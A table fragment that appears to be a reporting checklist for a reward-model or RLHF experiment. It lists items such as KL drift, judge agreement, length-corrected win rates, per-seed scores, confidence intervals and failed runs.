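| Drift | Full-response KL from the SFT model, in nats, for every arm |
| Final judge | Its name, how it differs from the selection judge, and its agreement with people in each arm |
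| Prompts | How many, from where, and whether any earlier stage used them |
| Style | Average length and share of lists in each arm; win rates before and after correcting for length |
| Seeds | How many, which layers change with the seed, and which models the arms share |
| Scores | One score per arm and seed, without averaging |
| Differences | Penalised minus λ = 0, and penalised minus single RM, each with its standard error and 95% interval |
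| Borrowed baselines | Whose code, and whether it reproduces a result from the original paper |
| Failures | Crashed or excluded runs; the likely cause if any arm ends below the SFT model |
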